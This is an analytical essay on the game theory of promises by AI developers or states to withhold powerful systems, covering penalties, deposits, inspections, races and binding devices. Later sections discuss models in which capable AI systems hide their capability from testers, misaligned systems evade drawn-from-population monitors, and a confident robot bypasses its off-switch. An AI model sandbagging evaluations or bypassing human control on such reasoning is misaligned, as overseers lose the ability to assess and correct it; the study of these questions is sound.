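When the holder can tie its hands, there is an equilibrium in which both types accept a penalty for releasing, the counterpart trusts them and neither releases. It exists if and only if m is at least G, the same condition as when both sides knew the payoffs. An aggressive holder accepts the penalty because it expects preventive action if it refuses, which would leave it with −3 instead of 0. With a smaller penalty, it would accept, wait and then release.

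The penalty cannot separate the types. Suppose that only restrained holders accepted it. The counterpart would then trust any holder that accepted, so an aggressive holder would get at least 0 by accepting, and more if G exceeded m. Refusing would lead to preventive action and a payoff of −3. The aggressive holder would therefore accept too, which contradicts the assumption.

The holder's type is irrelevant if the penalty stops both types, so the condition that m be at least G does not depend on β. Researchers call this penalty a signal, but it works by changing what the holder will want to do. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes the distinction between tying hands and sinking costs as one between commitment and signalling, and notes that scholars had often confused the two.

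A penalty has to outweigh even the most aggressive holder's gain, as Patell and Guest require, only if the counterpart insists on certainty. Under the β threshold, a smaller penalty can be enough. With three types of holder instead of two, for example, the counterpart might think there is a 60 per cent chance that the holder gains nothing from release, a 25 per cent chance that it gains 4 and a 15 per cent chance that it gains 20. Without a penalty, the risk of release is 40 per cent and the counterpart acts. A penalty of 4 stops the holder that would gain 4 but not the one that would gain 20, so the risk falls to 15 per cent and the counterpart accepts. This benefit doesn't appear in Patell and Guest's games because they have only one aggressive type, so a penalty stops either every aggressive holder or none.

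The equilibrium also depends on how the counterpart would respond if a holder offered no penalty. Patell and Guest assume the counterpart would expect the worst and attack. But if β is 0.1 and no holder offers a penalty, the counterpart will accept anyway, so an aggressive holder has good reason not to offer one, and this outcome is also an equilibrium. A holder may therefore never volunteer a penalty to a counterpart that is only mildly suspicious, and the counterpart will get one only if it makes clear that it would treat a refusal as a bad sign.

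A reducible cost leads to the same condition. A deposit that the holder gets back by withholding stops an aggressive holder if and only if it is worth at least 4. Patell and Guest think such costs are more promising than a leader's public pledge, because they don't rely on voters or foreign governments to punish a broken promise. But a deposit carries an extra risk for the holder, which in this game loses it if the counterpart takes preventive action anyway. With a deposit of 4, the holder would then lose 7 in total, compared with 3 if it had offered nothing. If offering nothing would certainly bring preventive action, the holder will make the deposit only if it thinks the chance of the counterpart acting anyway is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Accepting a penalty for release carries no such risk, because a holder that keeps its promise never pays it.

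### Why spending money does not prove restraint

A holder might instead try to show good faith by giving something up at once, for example by paying for a large public safety programme. But an aggressive holder has more reason to pay than a restrained one. If payment makes the counterpart accept, an aggressive holder gets 4 from release and avoids a loss of 3, so it would pay up to 7. A restrained holder only avoids the loss of 3, so it would pay up to 3. A payment that only the restrained holder would make would have to be at least 7 and at most 3, which is impossible, and the same contradiction arises whenever G is above zero. A payment of 5 should alarm the counterpart, since only an aggressive holder could find it worthwhile.

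The proof also covers the case where paying only improves the holder's chances of acceptance. Any such improvement is worth more to an aggressive holder than to a restrained one, so whenever a restrained holder is willing to pay, an aggressive holder is too, and gains more by doing so. The counterpart can therefore never take the payment as even partial evidence of restraint.

Instalment costs fail for the same reason. An aggressive holder will agree to pay for years if that gets it past the moment of danger, and a restrained holder will still pay no more than 3. Quek also points out that the holder may later stop paying. The promise to keep paying would then need its own commitment to make it credible.

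These results depend on the payment being equally burdensome for both types. In one of Slantchev's worked examples, the burden is unequal. Winning a crisis adds 10 to a challenger's payoff, while mobilising subtracts 5 if the challenger is tough and 11 if it is weak. A weak challenger would end up 1 worse off even if it were certain to win, so it never mobilises, and the defender can tell that a challenger who does is tough. If mobilising subtracts only 7 from the weak challenger's payoff, it bluffs as often as it would if mobilising subtracted nothing, but the defender resists 15 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, and war is about a third as likely.

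To separate holders in this way, a step would have to lower a restrained holder's payoff by no more than 3 and an aggressive holder's by at least 7. Such a step is hard to think of. Scrapping the servers needed for a launch would hurt only a developer planning to launch, but it would do so by making release less profitable, so it is closer to tying hands than to burning money. An advantage is that it would still discourage release if the developer's intentions changed.

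### Signalling restraint and signalling resolve

Costly signals have a better reputation in the study of international crises, but the most influential model there concerns the opposite message. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), a state wants to show that it would fight. Suppose a defender that would fight for an island values it at 10, while a bluffer values it at 4. If mobilising costs 5 and is enough to make the challenger withdraw, only the first will mobilise. The state that gains more from being believed is the one telling the truth. But when the message is restraint, an aggressive holder gains more from being believed than a restrained one does.

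Patell and Guest explain the difference by saying that a state with a decisive advantage can threaten others at almost no risk to itself. But their proof requires only that the aggressive party expects a net gain from using its power, so the result also applies to a developer for which release would be quite risky, as long as the developer thinks the risk is worth taking.

Fearon found that leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal, and that on average they do better by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though this makes war more likely. A leader who will suffer at home for backing down may end up fighting when challenged. This drawback disappears when the holder is signalling restraint. The holder is then penalized for using its power, so tying its hands makes conflict less likely by giving the holder less reason to release and the counterpart less reason to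 act.

Fearon noted as a puzzle that the logic ruling out bluffs does not operate in every real crisis. One possible reason is that real signals mix different kinds of cost. Slantchev argues that military actions both sink costs and tie hands. The model in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* includes both effects, and bluffing is possible in equilibrium. A developer's safety programme might also combine them. The money is gone whatever the developer does next, but if the programme has made its promise famous, breaking the promise will be more embarrassing. Based on the games above, only the embarrassment should reassure the counterpart.

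### When an aggressive holder would refuse the penalty

Patell and Guest find one case in which a penalty separates the types. Suppose an aggressive holder loses r if it leaves its power unused, perhaps because a rival then catches up, while a restrained holder isn't worried about this. An aggressive holder will refuse the penalty if it would rather face preventive action than accept the penalty and then either release or withhold. Releasing gives it G − m, so m must be at least G + k. Withholding gives it −r, so r must be at least k. In the base numbers, the penalty must be at least 7 and the loss from unused power at least 3. A restrained holder accepts the penalty because it never expects to incur it, and the counterpart can tell the types apart.

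The condition on r is hard to believe of a state, because it requires an aggressive government to prefer a war now to an advantage that it can't use. War also looks better in the model than it would be in reality, because it ends the game, so the aggressive state loses k but no longer fears a rival catching up. A real war would probably leave that fear in place, and might make it worse by destroying the state's laboratories. If the holder also loses r after preventive action, it gets −k − r by refusing the penalty and −r by accepting it and withholding. It then always accepts, and the types no longer separate.

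The assumption is more plausible for a company. A developer that withholds its best model while its competitors release theirs may lose most of its customers, whereas a regulation that binds the whole industry may do it much less harm. Such a developer could sensibly refuse a penalty and ask for regulation instead, and the government could infer from this that the developer would otherwise have released the model. Reducible costs allow separation under the same conditions. Sunk and instalment costs still don't, because a holder that has paid them and gained its power does better by using it, whatever the size of r.

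Separation may not be in the counterpart's interest. When the types separate, the counterpart takes preventive action against every aggressive holder, which lowers its own payoff by 2 and the holder's by 3. In the ordinary case, a penalty of 4 stops both types from releasing and nobody takes preventive action, although the counterpart never learns which type it is dealing with.

### When power or people change

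All these games fix the holder's gain and its type at the start. Patell and Guest think a real promise of restraint would face two problems that the games leave out. One, the power shift problem, is that a signal sent now has to remain credible once the holder has become much more powerful. A shift in power makes today's penalties look small, and it also makes past behaviour poor evidence. If a government has behaved well while other states could punish it, that is little evidence of how it would behave once they can't. Similarly, both types of developer would withhold models that would earn them almost nothing, so a record of withholding several such models is little evidence that a developer would withhold one worth a fortune.

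The type shift problem is that the holder's intentions may change between the promise and the decision. Patell and Guest cite the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Since no official has ever held the kind of power they describe, an adversary may expect the worst by default.

They model this by supposing that the counterpart has concluded from the signal that the holder is restrained, but that with probability p a restrained holder becomes aggressive before it can release. Accepting then costs the counterpart pL on average, while acting costs it c, so it accepts only if

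p ≤ c/L

This is the same β threshold, applied to the holder's future intentions. With the base numbers, the counterpart can tolerate a 20 per cent chance that the holder will change its mind.

On Patell and Guest's own assumptions, a higher risk that a restrained holder becomes aggressive can't break down the equilibrium in which both types tie their hands, although they say it can. That equilibrium exists only if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive holder's gain from release. A restrained holder that becomes aggressive would gain 4 from release but face a penalty of at least 4, so it would still have no reason to release. The counterpart could therefore accept even if it were certain of a change of heart. The bound matters only if the changed holder's gain exceeds the penalty, for instance because its new leaders value release at 20.

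The calculation also wrongly assumes that the counterpart believes the holder is restrained. When both types accept the penalty, the counterpart still thinks the holder is aggressive with probability β. If the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive holder, the chance of facing one at the end is β + (1 − β)p, and this must be no more than c/L. With β at 0.1, the counterpart can tolerate only an 11 per cent chance that a restrained holder becomes aggressive.

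A change in the holder's intentions can do real damage in the special case where the types separate. With a penalty of 7 and a loss of 5 from leaving the power unused, only a restrained holder accepts the penalty. If that holder later becomes aggressive, it will lose 5 by withholding but only 3 by releasing (a gain of 4 minus the penalty of 7), so it releases. The counterpart had good reason at first to think the holder was restrained, and Patell and Guest's bound applies here exactly as stated. The penalty would have to be at least 9 to remove the danger.

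The two problems are easier to compare as parts of a single condition: the chance that the holder's gain will exceed the penalty when the time comes must be no more than c/L. A power shift can raise the gain or make the penalty matter less, and new leaders may value release more than the old ones did. Patell and Guest mention letting the holder's incentives vary at random in this way but don't work it out.

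Suppose the penalty is 6, more than enough to stop an aggressive holder that gains 4, and β is 0.1. Economic growth then makes the penalty worth only 3 to the holder, so an aggressive holder would release. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a restrained holder has changed its mind, the risk of release is 14.5 per cent, and the counterpart still accepts. If that chance is 15 per cent, the risk is 23.5 per cent, and the counterpart acts. A promise can therefore survive if either the holder's intentions are steady enough or the penalty keeps its value.

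The length of the promise matters as well. Suppose that the counterpart starts out certain that the holder is restrained, that no effective penalty exists, and that each year there is a probability h that the holder changes its mind and releases the system. If the counterpart weights next year at δ, an open-ended promise has an expected cost to it of

hL / [1 − δ(1 − h)]

When δ is 0.9, this is below the cost of preventive action only if h is under about 2.4 per cent a year. If h is 5 per cent, the counterpart would reject an open-ended promise but could accept a five-year one, which has an expected cost of about 1.9. A six-year promise would have an expected cost of about 2.1, so the counterpart would act at the start.

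## When abilities or use of the system are hidden

A public launch of an AI system is hard to miss, but there are quieter ways to break a promise. A developer could give a few favoured customers access under a secrecy agreement, and a state could pass the system to one of its intelligence services. Suppose the counterpart detects a breach with probability q, and the holder then loses F. Release is worth G − qF to the holder on average, so the promise holds if

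qF ≥ G

With G at 4 and q at 0.5, F must be at least 8, as before. If the counterpart would notice only one breach in ten, F must be at least 40.

The holder can also choose how to break the promise. Suppose a public launch is worth 4 and the counterpart is certain to notice it, while quiet access for a few customers is worth 2 and has a 20 per cent chance of detection. A penalty of 4 stops the launch, but stopping the quiet access takes a penalty of 10. A government that sets the penalty by estimating what a launch would earn will set it too low to stop quiet access.

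A secret breach that continues over time can be easier to catch than one that happens once. If a developer serves secret customers for a year and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught each month, it has about a 46 per cent chance of being caught within the year. Handing over the weights happens only once and may leave nothing to find afterwards.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives a similar rule for a population of AI systems. Aligned systems, whose goals match people's, leave humans a share of resources, and misaligned systems leave them nothing. Misaligned systems spread if the chance of detection, multiplied by the fraction of resources that monitors remove from a detected system, is less than the share that aligned systems give up. If the monitors come from the population they monitor, detection gets worse as misaligned systems spread. Suppose aligned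 systems give up 20 per cent, monitors remove half of a detected system's resources, and detection starts at 80 per cent. Misaligned systems then die out if they make up less than half the population and take over if they make up more. A developer that relies on its own staff to report a breach has a similar weakness, because fewer of them will report it if more stand to gain from release.

False alarms limit how far a larger penalty can make up for poor detection. If the counterpart wrongly penalises an honest holder with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f)F ≥ G. With q at 0.5 and f at 0.1, F must be at least 10, so an honest holder loses at least 1 on average. If f rises to 0.3, F must be at least 20, and the average loss is at least 6. That is more than the 3 an honest holder would lose from preventive action, so it would rather not make the promise.

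### Collecting a penalty after release

The penalty is due after the release, when the holder may be unable to pay. Suppose a court would order a developer to pay 8, but the developer has only 5. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, it expects to gain 4 and lose 2.5 by releasing the system, so it releases it. A company close to bankruptcy has the least to lose from a penalty and may also need the revenue most. A state that has become much stronger by using the system may refuse to pay.

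The holder can also dispute what happened. A copy of the weights that turns up abroad looks the same whether the board approved the transfer, an employee sold the file or a thief took it. If the penalty covers only deliberate release, a holder that has broken its promise will claim theft. If it also covers theft, the holder has a reason to guard the weights, but it will sometimes be penalized even though it kept its promise, as it would be after a false alarm. A deposit with a third party guarantees payment only if the third party finds out about the breach.

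Detection can help even when the penalty is too small to deter anyone. Suppose the counterpart discovers half of all breaches early enough to have access cut off, which reduces its loss in those cases from 10 to 2. Its average loss from an aggressive holder then falls from 10 to 6, so it can accept the promise if the chance of facing one is up to a third, rather than a fifth. This works only while the system runs on computers that somebody can switch off, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

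### Proving that no other system exists

An inspector who visits a developer can check that the system on its servers is the one the promise covers and that only the test team has used it. It is much harder to check that nobody has kept a copy elsewhere or trained a second, undeclared system. To prove that no such copy or system exists, the developer would have to open to inspection every place where one could be.

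South Africa hid a nuclear weapons programme for almost two decades. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the country refused international inspections of its reactors, which made the United States suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it. South Africa still assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Its refusal did not show other governments how large the programme was, and they did not realise how far it had got.

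A clean inspection is reassuring only if the inspectors would probably have found a hidden system. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a developer has an undeclared system and would release it. If the inspectors had a 10 per cent chance of finding such a system, a clean report lowers the government's estimate only to 37.5 per cent, above the 20 per cent it can tolerate in the base game. For a clean report to lower the estimate to 20 per cent, the inspectors would need at least a 62.5 per cent chance of finding the system.

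The parties also have to agree on what counts as the same system. Otherwise the developer could retrain the model slightly, give it a new name and release it, and an inspector would have no breach to report.

### When showing capability helps, and when it starts a race

The counterpart may also be unsure how much harm a release would do. Suppose half of all systems would cause it a loss of 10 if released and the other half a loss of only 1, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the holder is aggressive. If the holder reveals nothing about the system, the counterpart expects to lose 2.2 by accepting the promise, so it takes preventive action instead, at a loss of 2. A holder with a mild system can avoid this by letting the counterpart test it, which lowers the expected loss to 0.4 and leaves both sides better off.

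A rival state that learns about a powerful system may hurry to build its own. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two states race to deploy a dangerous technology, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The less safety the winner chose, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that discovers it is far behind has little reason to cut corners on safety, since it would probably lose anyway. If it discovers that it is only slightly behind, both states have a strong reason to cut them.

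The balance between these effects depends on how decisive the race is, that is, on how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. In the most decisive race, the better performer always wins. If both states also know each other's capability, the leader's probability of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by η, capped at 1, where η is the share of the prize that a state loses if its rival wins. With η at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk, while one that is 0.09 ahead accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster. In less decisive races, disaster is less likely when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public capabilities become the more dangerous case once a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a state more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

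Their historical evidence consists of a few cases chosen to illustrate the model. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that an unproven boast can backfire. South Africa fits the model less well. It is used to show that secrecy can prevent a race when the gap is small, but South Africa was far behind the superpowers.

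A developer that announces it is withholding a system because it is too dangerous also reveals that such a system can be built. The news may discourage competitors who thought they were years behind, but those who doubted that the approach would work learn that it does. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even a proof of concept can increase competition. The promise may therefore reassure a government while making rival developers work faster.

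### How silence exposes a weak defender

Once a holder can prove that its system is mild, the counterpart will draw conclusions from its silence. The holder with the mildest system discloses it, so silence now means that the system is less mild than that. The holder with the next-mildest system then does better by disclosing than by being mistaken for the rest, and so on, until only the holder with the least mild system stays silent. Economists call this unravelling too.

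*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* contains a game in which unravelling is very bad for the party it exposes. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack without knowing the defender's strength, which affects the payoffs.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
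| Major attack | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

With no further information, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

Suppose the game also has an AI adviser that knows whether the defender is strong, can prove it publicly, and acts in the defender's interest. If the defender is strong, the adviser reveals this, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3 instead of 2. The attacker therefore takes silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. Revealing the weakness would lead to the same attack, so the adviser cannot help a weak defender. The defender's average payoff falls from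 2 to −3.5. As in the paper's game with a private adviser, only a binding policy of silence would prevent this loss and restore the average to 2.

The result depends on how likely the defender is to be weak. If that chance is above 75 per cent, the attacker launches a major attack even without the adviser. Proof of strength then protects strong defenders and leaves weak ones no worse off, so the adviser helps. Disclosure does harm in this game only when the attacker's uncertainty was deterring it from a major attack.

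The effect of withholding test results also depends on who notices. If a developer has published results for its last five models and publishes none for the sixth, a government will suspect that the sixth is dangerous. That is bad for the developer but useful to the public. If the results concern how well a hospital network can resist the model, an attacker can draw the same conclusion from their absence. In that case, it would be safer to decide what to publish before anyone sees the results.

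### Disclosing only to a party that has bound itself

Unravelling may not happen if the proof would also expose something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1 and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. The second country would win a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so it would accept a share of at least 0.7 if strong and 0.2 if weak. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely to be strong, it offers 0.2. A strong opponent then fights and expects 0.7, while the first country expects only 0.1.

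Inspectors could prove that the second country is strong, which would raise the offer to 0.7. But they would also learn where its defences are weak, and the first country could then attack there. Without the inspection, the first country would have to guess which of two places is weak, and it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong country gets 0.7 whether it fights or lets the inspectors in, so even a small loss from such an attack is enough to make it refuse inspection, and the two countries fight a war that both would have liked to avoid.

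DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. The second country admits the inspectors only if the first has already bound itself to offer a strong opponent, say, 0.75 and to leave the weak point alone. The second country then gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, and the first gets 0.25 instead of 0.1. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that parties with such commitment devices can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, provided it leaves each of them at least as well off as the others' punishment would. The theorem doesn't show that they will, because equilibria that are bad for everyone are also possible.

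Each side's device has to check what the other's will do, so the checking could go on forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton write computer programs that avoid this loop by disclosing and cooperating unconditionally with a small probability. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1 per cent, the cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems yet have the transparency this requires. A party would have to show that the code it shares is the code it runs, and sharing that code might reveal the information the party wanted to protect. They suggest a secure box in which copies of the two programs inspect each other, and which deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak information. A developer and a government could use a cruder version, in which inspectors may report only whether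 a system exceeds an agreed level of capability. That would protect the developer's trade secrets, but it would rely on trusting the inspectors, and the programs are meant to make trusted third parties unnecessary.

### A promise that depends on tests

In practice, a developer is more likely to promise "no release unless it passes our tests" than to promise never to release a system. An unconditional promise gives up the system's benefits even if the system turns out to be harmless. A conditional promise keeps those benefits available, but it protects the counterpart only as well as the tests do.

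Suppose 40 per cent of systems are dangerous and would cause the government a loss of 10 if released, while the rest are harmless and worth 4 to the developer. By promising never to release, the developer would forgo an average of 2.4 from harmless systems alone. Under the conditional promise, let e be the proportion of dangerous systems that pass. Even if the developer keeps its word, the government expects to lose 0.4 × e × 10, or 4e. Preventive action would mean a loss of 2, so the government accepts the promise if e is at most 0.5.

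The government may change its mind after a system passes. If e is 0.45, the government initially expects to lose 1.8, so it accepts. But a system that has passed has a 23 per cent chance of being dangerous, which raises the expected loss to 2.3. If the government can still take preventive action, it will, even though the developer has kept its promise. To prevent this, e must be at most 0.375.

The developer usually chooses the tests as well. Suppose a better test costs it 1 and lowers e from 0.5 to 0.1, which stops a further 16 systems in every 100. For each of these systems, the developer avoids the expected penalty qF but gives up a gain of 4. If qF is 4, just enough to deter a deliberate breach, the better test brings the developer no benefit. The test covers its cost only if qF is at least 10.25, so with a 50 per cent chance of detection F must be at least 20.5 instead of 8. The penalty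 must also apply to harmful systems that passed the tests, because a developer that is liable only for breaking its word can protect itself by choosing easy tests.

### When every highly capable system hides its capability

The proportion of dangerous systems that pass may depend on the systems as well as the tests. *Human-AI Mutualism* includes a game in which an AI system knows its own capability but its testers do not. The paper treats AI systems as if they pursued goals and makes no claim about their inner states. A highly capable system either shows its capability or hides it, which lowers its payoff by ζ. The testers detect hiding with probability η. They then either halt the system, which gives it 0, or let it continue, which gives it V. For a gatekeeper, these choices correspond to withholding or releasing the system.

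The theorem states that every highly capable system hides its capability, whether or not it is aligned, if

ζ < (1 − η)V

This holds in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which nobody randomises. For example, if V is 10, η is 0.5 and ζ is 2, hiding is worth 3 on average and showing is worth nothing. The incentive to hide disappears only if the testers detect at least 80 per cent of attempts.

The proof shows that people must let systems through after a low score. If they didn't, capable systems would gain nothing by hiding their abilities, so only weak systems would score low, and people would want to let those through. If people also let systems through after a high score, capable systems would have no reason to hide, and people would learn nothing about alignment from a high score. But the theorem assumes that people would halt a system if they knew only that it was highly capable, so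 they halt after a high score, and capable systems gain by hiding. This applies to aligned and misaligned systems alike, and an aligned system that cares about people has a further reason to hide, because it expects them to benefit if it continues. Concealment is therefore no evidence of misalignment. In the gatekeeper's terms, e is 1 − η for highly capable systems, whatever else the tests measure.

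The result also assumes that capability and alignment are independent, and that highly capable systems are rare enough for people to accept a system that looks weak. If people gain 2 from a weak system, lose 3 on average from a highly capable one and detect half of all concealment, they will accept a system that looks weak only if at most about 57 per cent of systems are highly capable. Above that share, there is no equilibrium without randomising.

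The weakest assumption is that hiding its capability is no harder for an aligned system than for a misaligned one. If training made aligned systems averse to deception, they might show their capability and be halted while the misaligned ones hid theirs. Concealment would then be evidence of misalignment, but the testers would stop the honest systems and let some of the dishonest ones through. *Human-AI Mutualism* cites experiments in which researchers got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests. These experiments show that a system can conceal its capability, but not that it would choose to do so in order to be released.

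The paper recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone. Another way to weaken the incentive to hide ability is to reduce what a system loses by scoring high. Suppose the holder allows highly capable systems, including any it catches hiding their ability, a limited use worth 7 to them. Hiding then gains a system 1.5 on average and loses it 2, so the system does better by showing what it can do. The holder would then have a second commitment problem, because it would have to make this offer credible to the system.

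### The off-switch game

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study the reverse case, in which a person knows her own preferences and a robot that wants to serve her is unsure of them. She shows it examples of her choices, and it then carries out a new action, does nothing or defers to her, which lets her switch it off. They find that the robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and that she has no incentive to lie to it.

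Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action would benefit her by 4 and a 40 per cent chance that it would harm her by 5. Acting at once is worth 0.4 to her on average. Deferring is worth 2.4 if she always decides correctly, and still 1.08 if she makes the wrong decision 30 per cent of the time. But if the robot is sure the action would benefit her by 4, it has a reason to bypass her, because acting is worth 4 and deferring to her, with the same 30 per cent error rate, is worth only 2.8.

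This helps explain why even an aligned system hides its capability in the game with testers. The robot defers to the person because the person knows more than it does about what matters to the decision. In the game with testers, however, an aligned system already knows that it is aligned and the testers don't, so it expects their decision to be worse than its own. A gatekeeper therefore can't assume that a system that readily defers about what people want will be equally open about what it can do.

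## Ways to bind the party that controls release

A device that binds the holder can raise the penalty for release, lower the gain from it, or make release harder to carry out or less harmful. The table gives the size of change needed in the base game, where release raises the holder's payoff by 4 and lowers the counterpart's by 10, and preventive action lowers the counterpart's payoff by 2 and the holder's by 3. The table assumes that every breach is discovered. If some are not, the penalties have to be larger.

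| Device | What it changes | Change needed | Who must be able to observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Penalty, through lost reputation | At least 4 | Those who would punish a breach |
| Contract or law | Penalty, or the chance that release goes ahead | At least 4 in expected losses | A court |
| Deposit in escrow | Penalty | At least 4 at the time of release | The third party holding it |
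| Automatic loss of assets | Penalty, and the certainty of paying it | At least 4 | The trigger, and a counterpart that knows about it |
| Delegated decision | The decision-maker's gain | From 4 to 0 or less | The counterpart |
| Deletion or hardware lock | Cost of releasing | At least 4 to rebuild or unlock | Inspectors |
| System built to refuse | Counterpart's loss | From 10 to 2 or less | Testers |
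| Mutual veto | Cost of releasing alone | At least 4 to bypass | Both parties |

### Pledges, laws and delegates

A public pledge binds the holder only if somebody will punish it for breaking the pledge. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. A developer has a similar problem with its customers, who are the people most likely to want the model. Government buyers may care more about a broken pledge. The prospect of losing their contracts deters release just as the prospect of losing any other income would, unless release would make the developer rich enough not to need the contracts.

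A law or contract can make the holder pay damages, or it can let a court stop the release in advance. If a court would stop 60 per cent of attempts in time, attempting a release is worth only 1.6 on average, so a penalty of 1.6 is enough to deter it. Court orders work best against a launch that takes weeks to prepare, whereas the holder could hand over the weights before a judge had read the application.

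A state is harder to bind because it writes its own laws. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could require its president to consult Congress before using force, which would make breaking a promise of restraint more embarrassing. Such a law would need careful wording. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never became law, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Similarly, a contract that forbids a "public launch" would not cover a private transfer of the weights.

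The holder could also give the decision to somebody who gains less from release. Leskelä calls this strategic delegation and gives the example of a manager whose job is to keep a company in its market, whatever the profit, and who therefore responds differently to threats. In the release game, a board that cared enough about the counterpart's loss would refuse to release the system. Leskelä notes that the delegate's incentives have to be credible. The board provides no protection if the holder can dismiss it before the launch.

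### Deposits and automatic penalties

In an escrow arrangement, a third party takes custody of some of the holder's assets and keeps or destroys them if the holder breaks its promise. Patell and Guest point out that the deposit stops deterring release as soon as the holder gets it back. They propose depositing something that the owner can use without possessing it. For example, the United States could house many AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

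The deposit also has to keep up with the gain from release. Suppose the gain is 1 in the first year and doubles every year. A deposit of 4 equals the gain in the third year but is only half the gain in the fourth. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one made up of things that AI can't make more abundant, such as historical artefacts. A growing deposit can also warn the counterpart. If the holder misses a top-up due in the second year, when the gain is still 2, the counterpart learns of the danger while the old deposit still deters release.

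A very powerful holder might take the deposit back by force. If the third party can destroy the deposit at the first sign of a breach, the holder has to overpower both the third party and the counterpart at once, which is harder than overpowering one of them.

Somebody still has to decide to impose the penalty, and by then may prefer not to. An automatic penalty avoids this. One of Patell and Guest's examples is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when it detects an American first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation. They see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could report serious non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would then return by default unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

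The device could go off by mistake or because an enemy has faked the signal. Suppose the penalty is 8, and the holder values next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's and intends to keep its promise forever. If the risk of a false trigger is 5 per cent a year, the holder loses about 2.8 on average from the device, slightly less than the 3 it would lose from preventive action. At 10 per cent it would lose about 4.2, and an honest holder would refuse the device. Giving somebody the power to cancel the penalty would help with mistakes, but Patell and Guest worry that a dominant state could use that power to escape punishment.

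The counterpart also has to know that the device exists, because a secret device can't influence its decision. Leskelä mentions automatic nuclear control systems that the Soviet Union presumably built during the Cold War to retaliate on sensor readings alone. The Soviet government told outsiders little about them.

### Removing the ability to release

If the holder deletes the weights, it has nothing to release, but it can train the system again. Deletion therefore works like a penalty equal to the cost of rebuilding, and that cost is falling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. If rebuilding costs 30 now and the cost falls at that rate, it will be 10 after one year and 3.3 after two.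 If the holder gains 4 from release, deletion would then restrain it for a little under two years, or for longer if the gain also falls as competitors catch up.

Hardware could restrict a system without destroying it. Patell and Guest discuss chips that enforce limits on what runs on them, but these might take several years to develop. Simple limits would be easier to enforce than complicated ones. For example, a weapon that must not enter a rival's territory only has to detect its own location, while a weapon that may fire only in self-defence has to detect whether an attack has occurred. Each side would also have a reason to argue for a definition of attack that it secretly knew how to exploit. For the same reasons, a lock that allows a model to run only in one building is more promising than one that allows it to run only for safe purposes.

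Releasing a system does less harm if the system is built to refuse dangerous requests. If refusals reduced the counterpart's loss from 10 to less than 2, the counterpart would no longer need the promise. Current methods are not reliable enough for this. Patell and Guest note that users have often got systems to do what their developers trained them to refuse, and that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo that training. Refusals therefore offer more protection when the developer keeps the system on its own servers.

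All these limits apply to a particular system, so the holder can build a successor without them. Patell and Guest consider designing a system to refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same limits. This would be technically very hard, and it could be dangerous even if it worked. Developers need to be able to correct a system's goals if they turn out to be wrong, and somebody could use the same technique to make malicious goals permanent. A less drastic solution is to treat building an unrestricted successor as a breach, so that the holder loses its deposit, but this works only if somebody finds the successor.

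### Stopping the successor from being built

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict training to deal with successors. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

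The agreement would also restrict research. Otherwise, if the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a run at the lower limit could match today's banned runs in just over four years. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects, so the parties would in effect be agreeing to preventive action in advance.

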